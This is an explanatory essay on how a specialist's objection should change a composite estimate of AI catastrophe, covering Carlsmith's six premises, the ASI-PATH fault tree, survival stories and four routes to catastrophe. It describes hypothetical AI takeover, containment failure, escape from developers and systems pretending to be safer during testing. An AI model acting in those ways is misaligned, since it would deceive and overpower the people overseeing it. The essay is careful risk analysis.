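# How far a specialist's objection to one step should move an estimate of AI catastrophe

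## What a composite estimate of AI catastrophe is

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, brought about through artificial intelligence. People who study the risk often estimate its probability. Some make a direct estimate, which is a single judgment about the catastrophe as a whole. Others make a composite estimate by splitting the catastrophe into several claims from different fields, giving each claim a probability and combining the results. For example, one claim may be about the economics of building AI systems and another about how software could physically overpower people. Each claim is called a step, and a sequence of steps that ends in catastrophe is called a route.

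Hardly anyone is an expert on every step. An economist may accept most of the case but deny that a powerful AI system would gain by seizing resources. A roboticist may deny that such a system could do enough in the physical world, and a machine-learning researcher may deny that it would pursue goals of its own. Each has special authority on only one step. If a reader's estimate was 10% before hearing the economist, what it should be afterwards depends on how the steps fit together.

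### Conditional probability and the structure of a case

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. The probability that both are true is then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

A longer list works the same way: one judges each new claim on the supposition that all the earlier claims hold, and multiplies.

Multiplication suits a case in which every condition on the list has to happen for a catastrophe to occur. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such a case conjunctive. The probability of catastrophe then cannot exceed that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive case any single condition is enough, so the probability of catastrophe cannot fall below that of the most likely one. Suppose that one route to catastrophe has a probability of 5% and another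 3%. The chance that at least one of them occurs is 8% if they can never occur together, but only 5% if the second occurs only when the first does. If somebody then shows that the first route is impossible, the remaining probability is about 3% if the routes could never occur together, and zero if the second could occur only with the first.

The same entry points out that real cases mix the two structures. For example, a disaster might follow if A and B are both true, or if C is true.

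A valid argument with a false premise can still have a true conclusion. For example, someone might argue that whales are fish, that all fish live in water, and that whales therefore live in water. A zoologist who refutes the first premise removes one reason for believing the conclusion, but the conclusion is still true. How much less confident someone should then be depends on their other reasons for believing it. A person who has seen whales from a boat need not revise anything, but one who relied on the argument alone should return to the estimate they would give for an unfamiliar animal.

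### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives a composite estimate and shows every step. Carlsmith, who wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how likely it was that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He used the term to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically reach. He excluded catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and those that an AI system with bad objectives causes without seeking power.

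The table gives his premises in plain words. Each value is conditional on the premises above it, and the last column gives the running product.

| | Claim about the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve | 65% | 65% |
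| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
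| 6 | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. The third and fifth premises, at 40% each, lower it most. On the third, he expected full control over a system's objectives to be very difficult, but found it much harder to say whether systems would behave acceptably in the circumstances they would actually meet. Training might remove most of the visible power-seeking, and testing might expose much of the rest. But a system might pretend to be safer than it was, or a company under competitive pressure might deploy a system it knew was dangerous. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, which he equated with about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the disempowerment of everybody, and the world might bring the problem under control in between.

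His other doubts were smaller. He gave the second premise 80% because collections of specialised tools might do most useful work without the relevant kind of planning. On the fourth, he expected a good number of warning shots, which are early, smaller failures that would prompt a response, but he was pessimistic about international coordination. He admitted that he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

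It is easy to forget that each of these values is conditional on the earlier premises. The fifth premise has a probability of 40% given the first four, but with nothing assumed its probability is the product of the first five values, about 5.4%. A reader who put 5.4% in the fifth row would count the doubts about premises 1 to 4 twice and get a total near 0.7%. Removing a premise can also change the values that were conditional on it. In an appendix, Carlsmith dropped the premise about incentives and restated the argument with three premises. He lowered his probability for the claim about the difficulty of building safe systems from 40% to 35%, because he no longer assumed strong incentives and thought that without them an unsafe system would less easily look worth deploying.

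Carlsmith also said that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false. His product is the probability that all six hold, so if the six values are right, it is a lower bound on the probability of the kind of catastrophe he had in mind. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one by accident, even though deploying it did not look attractive. Systems that don't fit the description in the first premise might also seek power. He would have added "maybe" a percentage point or two for all such cases. He thought that the premises captured his main uncertainties well enough, and that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one or more of them were false.

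His examples all concern the first three premises, because the fifth comes close to describing the catastrophe itself. If power-seeking AI never disempowers humanity, little seems to be left of this particular worry. More of it remains if only the second premise is false. So even within one short list of steps, rejecting some premises can change the total much more than rejecting others.

Carlsmith published these figures in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new values for the premises. The total can double without a large change to any one premise. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% and leaving the sixth unchanged gives 10.4%. He had already asked readers not to put much weight on the original numbers. When he entered low-end and high-end values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and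 his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was considering at the time. He also said that the people he discussed the subject with most often were heavily selected for being worried about it.

### How far current estimates spread

More recent figures come mostly from surveys, which differ in what they measure as well as in their results. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts answered questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. For the period to 2100, the median expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks instead about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species",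 as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 survey. The median answer in that survey was 5% and the mean 16.2%. AI Impacts collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Some insiders give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade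 at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in an interview series covered by SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, though the makers of the series concede that their sample is not representative.

These estimates cover different events. If an AI system released a plague that killed a fifth of humanity but left the survivors in charge, that would count in the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate but not in AI Impacts'. A permanent loss of control in which nobody died would count only in AI Impacts'. The two 10% medians therefore agree less than they appear to. The institute's median is also conditional on rapid progress, which it describes as AI that matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

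The survey figures are also direct estimates. A researcher who answers 10% has not said which steps the figure rests on, or whether it rests on steps at all, so it is not obvious which step an economist's objection would apply to. The institute's two conditional figures come closest to isolating a step, with the median changing by a factor of five depending on the speed of AI progress. The panel's written comments show another step, because its members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of the world's population. Carlsmith had the same doubt about his fourth premise.

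### Two simple answers

People tend to reply to a specialist's objection in one of two ways. Some say that the case for catastrophe needed the step and the step is false, so the estimate should collapse. Others say that the step belonged to only one of many ways a catastrophe could happen, so the estimate can stay where it was.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, from September 2026, includes two catastrophe scenarios and a specialist's objection. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found it easy to imagine a much smarter AI system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent proponent of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone, suggested that AI might not need to trick anyone and could synthesise organisms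 in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, doubted the biology. He said that the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and that one misplaced piece makes the whole thing fail.

Xing's objection concerns engineered pathogens, and an AI system that took control by other means would not need one, so the first reply is wrong to treat the objection as disposing of the danger. The second reply is wrong to assume that Soares's story can simply replace Larsen's if Larsen's fails. The automated laboratory replaces only the human helper, and the organism still has to work in both stories, so Xing's objection applies to both with nearly the same force.

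Each reply would be correct if the estimate had a certain structure. The first would be right if every route to catastrophe depended on the disputed step and the specialist were certainly correct about it. The second would be right only if the routes that don't depend on the step were probable enough to support the whole estimate by themselves, which would mean that the disputed route had added almost nothing to it.

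## Writing the estimate down as routes and steps

How much an objection weakens a case depends on how the disputed claim connects to the others, and ordinary prose seldom makes that clear. Engineers who study accidents show such connections in a fault tree. They write the accident, called the top event, at the top of the page, and below it the events and conditions that could cause it, each with its own causes beneath. A gate joins each entry to those directly below it. An AND gate means that all of the lower entries must occur for the upper one to occur, while an OR gate means that one is enough. Analysts have drawn fault trees for nuclear power stations and for nuclear war.

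Carlsmith's six premises make a small fault tree, with the catastrophe at the top and a single AND gate below it. A tree for AI catastrophe as a whole would start with an OR gate with one branch per route, and each route would have its own AND gate and steps.

The reader then marks each claim as required by one route, required by several, or an illustration that no route needs. In Larsen's and Soares's stories, the working pathogen is a required step, while the human helper and the automated laboratory are illustrations. To test a claim, the reader supposes it is false and tries to tell the story without it. If the story still reaches its end, the claim was an illustration, and a specialist who refutes it has removed only an example. That may still count for something, since someone who refuted every example ever offered for a step would have given a fair reason to doubt the step.

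### ASI-PATH and its six conditions

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one much-discussed route. Humans build a "seed AI", which can improve its own hardware or software. The improved system makes further improvements, and so on, in a process called takeoff. Takeoff ends in a superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Barrett and Baum named their tree ASI-PATH. Six conditions stand near the top, and all six must hold:

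1. Superintelligence from takeoff is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so that a superintelligence gains the decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum gave none of these a probability, because they thought rigorous figures would need much more research. Even without figures, the tree is enough to compare two objections.

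Most of its detail is in the alternatives beneath the six conditions. A seed AI could be a system with human-level general intelligence, a system that is poor at most things but very good at AI research, or a design that copies part of the human brain. It could also be a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of an entire human brain. That would require researchers to scan a brain in enough detail, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model. Barrett and Baum also left branches marked "other" for designs outside their list.

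Suppose a neuroscientist denies that anybody will ever scan a brain well enough for emulation. The other designs for a seed AI remain, so the second condition loses only the probability that a seed AI would have come from emulation and from nothing else. Now suppose a computer scientist denies the first condition, that takeoff is possible. Barrett and Baum cite Bringsjord and colleagues, who thought it far from certain that humans could create human-level AI, or that such an AI could start a chain ending in superintelligence. If takeoff is impossible, the top event has zero probability, however many designs there are. By contrast, the neuroscientist's objection may barely lower the probability of the top event, even if the two critics are equally expert and equally sure. Routes that don't involve takeoff survive both objections, but they would appear on a different branch of a larger tree.

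An economist's objection that takeoff would be slow should lower the estimate by an intermediate amount. Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which is too rapid for people to intervene, from a soft one, which leaves them time. Either can lead to the top event, so the objection rules out only the hard route. But it also affects the third and fourth conditions, because people with more time have a better chance of containing the system or correcting its goals.

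It is easy to confuse AND and OR gates. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the superintelligence fails, but their next sentence says that it fails if a seed AI takes off *and* the resulting superintelligence is not contained. Only the "and" fits their definition of containment as any measure that stops a superintelligence from gaining the decisive advantage, because if the limits on takeoff hold, there is no superintelligence to contain. A specialist who shows that the limits will hold therefore rules out the whole route. Under an OR gate, the same finding would rule out only one of the two ways to meet the third condition.

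Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw. Designers might build safety measures into a seed AI before takeoff, and might also correct its goals during takeoff. If either measure is enough by itself, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, so the gate is AND. If safety requires both, one failure is enough, so the gate is OR. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested that a modeller could give each possibility a probability. This seems the right way to record a disagreement about structure. If a machine-learning researcher proved that correction during takeoff always works, that would close the route under an AND gate but not under an OR gate.

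### From survival stories to a probability of doom

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) classifies the ways humanity could survive. The paper's argument for catastrophe has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise is false, and the paper describes two ways for each to be false. The first premise fails if scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau) or if humanity bans the research (cultural plateau). The second fails if the goals of powerful systems keep them from destroying humanity (alignment) or if people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would do it (oversight).

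They raise difficulties for each story. Against a technical plateau, they cite the money and talent going into AI, and add that millions of merely human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to hold everywhere, though each country or company could gain by breaking it. Alignment has to overcome competition between humans and AI systems over scarce resources and control. Oversight has to work almost perfectly, because the period in question is a few thousand years, over which small risks add up.

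Any one of the stories is enough for survival, so doom requires all four to fail. Take the stories in the order given. Let p₁ be the probability that the first one fails, p₂ the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on up to p₄. Then

P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Someone who gives each story a 50% chance, on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed, gets a probability of doom of 6.25%. At 10% for each story the result is about 66%, and at 90% it is one in ten thousand. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on doom. The stories need not be equally likely, of course. With 10% for the technical plateau, 20% for the cultural one, 50% for alignment and 40% for oversight, doom comes to 21.6%. A person who can say only that each story has a chance of between 5% and 25% ends up somewhere between 32% and 81%.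 (The preprint gives 24% for the lower figure, but 0.75 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.32.)

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Even a reader who is 80% confident of a plateau would have to give alignment and oversight together more than a 75% chance of working to stay below 5%.

In this formula, an objection always lowers one factor, and the total falls in proportion. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the authors have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. He compares such systems with nation-states, which often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. The authors reply that states deter each other because their powers are comparable, and that humanity might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI system. If a reader sides with Svarc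 and raises the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the probability of misalignment falls from 50% to 10%, and the probability of doom falls to a fifth of what it was.

That fall is probably too large, because the factor for alignment covers more than one route. Cappelen and colleagues intend their argument to cover a terrorist group that misuses a powerful AI system as well as a system that goes rogue. Once both plateaus have failed, alignment and oversight have to prevent both disasters. A comparison between AI systems and nation-states gives no reason to expect that an obedient system would refuse to help terrorists. A reader who raises the figure to 90% because of that comparison also assumes, without argument, that misuse is hardly possible.

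In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) makes the more serious criticism that humanity might survive for a reason that isn't on the list. For example, many superhuman AI systems might keep one another from taking over, even if some of them are beyond anyone's control and have goals that conflict with ours. In this case, development has not reached a plateau, the systems are not aligned, and nobody oversees them in any normal sense. If the estimator never considered such a case, the calculated probability of doom is too high.

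A fifth story labelled "anything else" would complete the list, but as Dung says, nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they have no concrete idea of. The answer would depend almost entirely on how many unknown stories one imagines. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) calculates that the chance of doom falls from 6.25% to about 3.1% if the extra story has a 50% chance, and to 0.39% if it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance.

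Dung's solution is to calculate both an upper and a lower bound on the probability of doom. A list of survival stories may omit some ways to survive, so it gives the upper bound. A list of "destruction stories", of which Carlsmith's argument is one, may omit some ways to be destroyed, so it gives the lower bound. If somebody's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

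Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this in principle, and were happy to add the case of many competing AI systems as a fifth story. They doubted that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compared it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list may be incomplete, but the friend is unlikely to stay away for a reason that isn't on it. The comparison seems weak, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI.

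Both bounds also depend on the probabilities that people enter. Grossi points out that humans would probably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that these methods fail if alignment fails. If half of the possible methods of oversight rely on AI in this way, the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed is 25% rather than 50%, and the probability of doom rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. The formula is correct, because it already uses the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, but people may instead enter the chance they would give to oversight in general. A specialist who says that oversight will probably work may also be assuming that the overseers are aligned, so it is worth asking whether they are.

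### The main routes to catastrophe

Listing several routes began as an answer to critics who said that the case for AI risk relied on a chain of events, each of which had to occur. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, replied that there were several chains, any one of which would be enough. He gave four possibilities for the step in which an AI system gains a decisive advantage over humanity: a stock of powerful hardware that suddenly becomes useful, AI systems that design ever faster hardware, AI systems that design ever more intelligent AI systems, and a gradual transfer of work and responsibility to machines.

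All four are ways of getting past the same step, so they belong under an OR gate. That gate is one entry under an AND gate, alongside others such as the system's willingness to use its advantage. Having four ways to gain power makes that step more likely, but not the others. A full answer to the critics needs routes that differ in most of their steps. Sotala partly provided this in a later chapter. His summary of it, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, includes a table of options that readers can combine into their own scenarios.

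There is no standard list of routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares several ways of dividing them up and calls the results "fairly subjective". The four routes below are useful because an objection can defeat one of them without affecting the others.

The most familiar route is takeover by misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want. One or more of these systems become powerful enough to defeat human resistance, and do so. ASI-PATH and Carlsmith's argument are both versions of this route. It doesn't require a malicious human or an AI system that improves itself. The system doesn't have to surpass humans at everything, and Sotala thinks enough skill in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation might be sufficient. The system also doesn't have to escape from its developers, because they might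 release it for profit or because they trust it. They might even keep it confined but follow all its advice, which would still put it in control.

On a second route, which Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over time. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a slow loss of control over the large systems that people depend on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Firms and governments hand over one function after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, until they can no longer take those functions back. This route needs no hostile plan, weapon or sudden seizure of power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a related process in which many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the displacement of workers, weaken institutions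 and markets until a modest shock makes them collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this risk "accumulative", in contrast to "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event does the damage. The collapse must be irreversible, but the accumulative route needs neither a superintelligence nor a machine that ends up in charge.

A few people might also use AI to seize power, a danger that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examined in 2025. Anyone who wants to take over a country by force ordinarily needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did their work could make that cooperation unnecessary. This route requires people who intend to seize power and who control capable enough systems. The systems don't need goals of their own, and the route works better if they are obedient. A machine-learning researcher who shows that AI systems reliably do as they are told therefore weakens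 the case for takeover by a misaligned system and, if anything, strengthens the case for this route.

Catastrophic misuse requires the least from the AI system. Someone who wants to kill on an enormous scale uses AI to obtain the means, such as a biological weapon. The system may only give advice, so it doesn't have to seek power, escape or hold a position of responsibility. But the weapon has to work, which makes this route vulnerable to Xing's objection about engineered pathogens. Many versions of misuse depend entirely on the pathogen, while a misaligned system might have other ways to take over. The estimator also has to decide how large AI's contribution must be for the catastrophe to count. Cappelen and colleagues note that if AI only slightly increased the abilities of an already powerful terrorist group, one could say that something other than AI had destroyed humanity.

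The table marks some common claims against the four routes.

| Claim | Takeover by a misaligned system | Gradual loss of influence | Seizure of power by a few people | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have goals that conflict with people's | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| AI surpasses humans in all respects | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
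| AI escapes from its developers | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| People or institutions give AI wide responsibility | In some versions | Required | In most versions | Not required |
| There is a means of killing or overpowering people | In most versions | Not required | Required | Required |
| Somebody intends the harm | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
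| The result is permanent | Required | Required | Required | Required |

No route depends on the second or third claim, although both appear in many accounts of the danger. All four routes depend on the last claim, which gets much less attention. A convincing argument from a historian that societies recover from almost any disaster or tyranny would lower the estimate for every route, except for outcomes in which everyone dies.

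### Choices and common mistakes

A tree can have as many entries as its author likes. Dung expects concrete scenarios to be easier to judge than general premises, which is a reason for splitting. Barrett and Baum split their fourth condition, the failure of human attempts to make an AI's goals safe, into thirty entries by combining three approaches to safety, five ways for each to fail and two periods in which the failure could happen. But few people have thirty separate opinions on the subject, and critics of long lists say that splitting an event into many stages makes it look too unlikely.

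It seems best to stop dividing steps once each objection under discussion has its own entry. For Xing's objection, "an AI system acquires the means to kill everybody" is too broad, because his doubts concern pathogens and not other weapons. Separate entries for the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly would be too detailed, since a reader who isn't a biologist would have to ask Xing again to judge them.

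Routes can also overlap. Sotala notes that an AI system which had gradually acquired a great deal of power might then find a way to seize the rest, and that future lies on two routes at once. A group that had seized power with the help of AI might likewise lose control of its own systems. Adding up the probabilities of the routes would count such futures twice. Dung recommends putting the routes in order and counting each one only where the earlier ones have not occurred. For two routes A and B, with ¬A meaning that A does not occur, this gives

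P(A or B) = P(A) + P(¬A) × P(B | ¬A).

Parts of a tree can overlap, and one part can also influence another without a gate between them. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads governments to cut off funds for AI research, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway. Research on controlling such systems would have fallen behind by then, so the funding cut would have made oversight less likely to work. Barrett and Baum show such influences with arrows between entries. A reader working on paper can do the same, and should follow the arrows before deciding that an objection affects only one step.

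A more common mistake is to write an optional step as a required one. Philosophers have objected that intelligence isn't a single quantity, so "more intelligent than humans in all respects" may be incoherent. If a tree includes superintelligence as a required step, this objection could rule out the whole route. It has very little effect on the estimate if the step is instead "capable enough to defeat human resistance", because, as Sotala says, the system only has to be superior in the respects that matter. Critics are hardly to blame for this mistake, since Sotala admits that people who describe a single detailed scenario invite objections to its details, and that those objections are correct.

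Advocates of the case for catastrophe make the opposite mistake when they call a step optional without naming a possible replacement. Someone who answers Xing by saying that an AI system would find another way has added a route without describing it. That route may deserve some probability, but it has the same defect as the "anything else" story on the list of ways to survive.

Finally, some routes end in something that isn't AI catastrophe. Sotala uses "catastrophic" for harm on a global scale with ten million or more deaths, and in one of his scenarios several AI systems do terrible damage before people contain them. Humanity survives and keeps control over the future. A dictatorship that a few people set up with the help of AI also falls outside the definition, since humans still control the future. Counting it requires a further step, with its own probability, in which the rulers lose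 control to their machines or bring about extinction.

The definition of catastrophe also affects which steps are required. Barrett and Baum assume that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself a catastrophe, so their tree also requires three conditions about the superintelligence's goals and behaviour. If permanent loss of control does count, even a superintelligence that ruled kindly forever would be a catastrophe, and a specialist could not rule out the route by showing that its goals would be safe. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy as doom, but not the loss of political control alone. In one of their versions of survival, AI systems seize the Earth and leave humanity to flourish in a kind of wildlife refuge. If that future counts as a catastrophe, their 6.25% leaves it out and Dung's upper bound does not hold.

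## Finding out what the specialist denies and how far to believe it

Suppose a specialist says that AI will never kill everybody because robots can't even fold laundry. The specialist has stated a conclusion about the whole argument and a fact about robots, but hasn't said which step of the argument is unlikely. Before changing any probability, the reader has to work out which step, if any, the fact makes less likely.

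### Matching the objection to a step

Many objections are about present systems. Suppose a route to catastrophe needs AI systems that can carry out plans lasting several months by 2070, and a computer scientist replies that no existing system can do so. That may be true, but it counts against the step only if the scientist also has a reason to think the limitation will last until then.

Others deny that something will happen by a date earlier than the one in the estimate. A roboticist might deny that capable general-purpose robots will exist by 2035, when the estimate runs to 2070. If the reader gave the step a probability of 50%, with 10% for the period to 2035 and 40% for the years after, and the roboticist is certainly right, the 10% is ruled out and the step's probability falls to 40/90, or about 44%. It should fall further if the cause of the delay would continue after 2035.

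An objection can also refute a stronger claim than the route needs. The argument that intelligence isn't a single quantity does this, and so does the philosopher's argument that a machine cannot want anything because it has no inner life. A takeover needs a system that acts effectively towards some end, and a chess program does that without wanting to win. Finally, an objection may concern one vivid scenario, as Xing's did, when the step could also come true in other ways.

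The simplest precaution is to show the specialist the step and ask for its probability. Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, a teaching page on collecting such opinions, recommends defining the question clearly, splitting complex judgments into simpler ones and keeping technical judgments separate from value judgments. An economist who thinks fear of AI will lead to bad regulation may well be right, but that is no reason to lower the probability of a step.

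Whoever asks the question should also tell the specialist to assume that the earlier steps hold. Otherwise a roboticist may answer 10% only because they doubt that AI systems will ever surpass the best human engineers, which an earlier step already covers.

Often the reader can't question the specialist and has only an article or an interview. It then helps to try rewriting the objection as a sentence that begins "This step is false because" and see whether the source supplies the rest.

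### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating a reason for a belief. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion (University of Groningen, *Pollock's undercutters and rebutters*). In Pollock's example, someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red. If they learn that a red lamp is shining on it, they lose their reason for the conclusion, but they have not learned that the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light. If the manufacturer tells them that the object is white, they have a reason to deny that it is red.

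Undercutting the argument for a step and giving evidence that the step is false lead to different numbers. Suppose a reader gave a step 20% until an argument persuaded them to raise it to 60%. If a specialist shows that the argument is worthless, the specialist has undercut it, and the step should return to 20%. Evidence that the step is false can take it below 20%, depending on how strong the evidence is. An undercutting objection can also partly succeed, since McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, notes that defeat includes weakening the support for a belief as well as removing it. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the specialist has refuted the argument should be at about 40%.

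To do this, the reader has to know what the 60% was based on. Scott Sturgeon argued that an undercutting defeater has force only when combined with a belief about what one's own belief is based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this. The dispute hardly matters in practice, because somebody who can't remember why they gave a step 60% can't tell how much of the 60% an undercutting objection should remove.

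Svarc's criticism of Cappelen and colleagues contains both kinds of objection. His complaint that they had not substantiated their claim about destructive conflict is undercutting. By itself, it would only return readers to the probability of conflict they would have given without the paper's argument. His comparison with nation-states is a rebuttal, because it offers a reason to expect powerful AI systems and humanity to coexist. The authors' reply about deterrence undercuts that comparison. If the reply works, it removes this reason to expect coexistence, but it doesn't show that conflict is likely.

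"There is no evidence for that" rebuts a claim only if evidence should have appeared by now if the claim were true. If nobody had ever caught an AI system deceiving its developers, that would be strong evidence against the claim that AI systems already do so every day. A lack of observed cases counts much less against a claim about systems that nobody has built yet, since there has been little opportunity to observe anything.

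*Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues that Pollock's two categories omit some important ways of attacking an argument. One that often comes up with composite estimates is to accept every step but deny that together they amount to a catastrophe. A specialist who does this has found a missing step, which needs its own entry and probability. The existing entries and probabilities can stay as they are.

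### What the specialist is expert on

Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and the common cold, but medical researchers tested the claim and found it was false. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne says an expert has both enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to evaluate that evidence well. A trespasser lacks one or both.

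Experts trespass easily because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. One of his examples is what caused the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. The probability of AI catastrophe is another hybridized question. He advises experts either to acquire the missing expertise or to hold confident views only on questions within their own field. He counts conditional claims as within it. A biologist can therefore say, without trespassing, that an AI system would need years to produce a certain organism *if* it had no better laboratory than people have, but whether it would have a better one is outside the biologist's field.

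A virologist might say that AI could never cause a catastrophe by designing a virus. She knows how viruses infect cells and why most altered viruses fail, and the reader should take her word on both. But her claim also covers what a designer far more capable than any virologist could achieve, and nobody has observed such a designer. Her expertise also doesn't cover how much of the total risk of AI catastrophe depends on viruses.

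Knowledge of a mechanism is still useful in new conditions if the mechanism stays the same. Ballantyne describes a 1908 experiment, repeated in 1941, in which boys fired at an underwater target. Some of them had first learned how water bends light, and when the target's depth changed, they needed fewer shots to hit it than the others did. But Ballantyne adds that the lesson might not help with a liquid that had different properties. The virologist's knowledge carries over well to limits set by chemistry, which a cleverer designer can't change, but less well to limits set by the time human teams take to find out what works. An expert can also be wrong through no fault of their own. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert in the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken.

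A specialist who goes on to judge the overall risk of catastrophe is doing what Ballantyne calls trespassing, which is judging questions outside one's own field. He considers three defences of it: that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, and that the trespasser's skills carry over. He thinks experts can rarely rely on any of them. The second would work here if the specialist proved that a step was false and every route to catastrophe depended on that step. But whether every route depends on it is a question outside the specialist's field.

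Ballantyne's argument that trespassers should reduce their confidence applies just as well to generalists. A person who gives probabilities to steps in economics, robotics and machine learning, without expertise in any of them, is trespassing in all three. Reducing confidence can mean raising a probability as well as lowering it, so a generalist should be as willing to raise a 2% estimate for an unfamiliar step as to lower a 95% one.

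As a remedy, he suggests collaborating with people from the other fields, who can check one's answer against what they know. Other philosophers are more tolerant. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can defend themselves by pointing to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer. *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration* (2023) argues that scientists who testify to their collaborators on matters outside their own fields may seriously hamper the work but may also benefit it. Courts may need a stricter rule. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) maintains that an expert witness who strays into another field is still trespassing even if they say they are not speaking as an expert.

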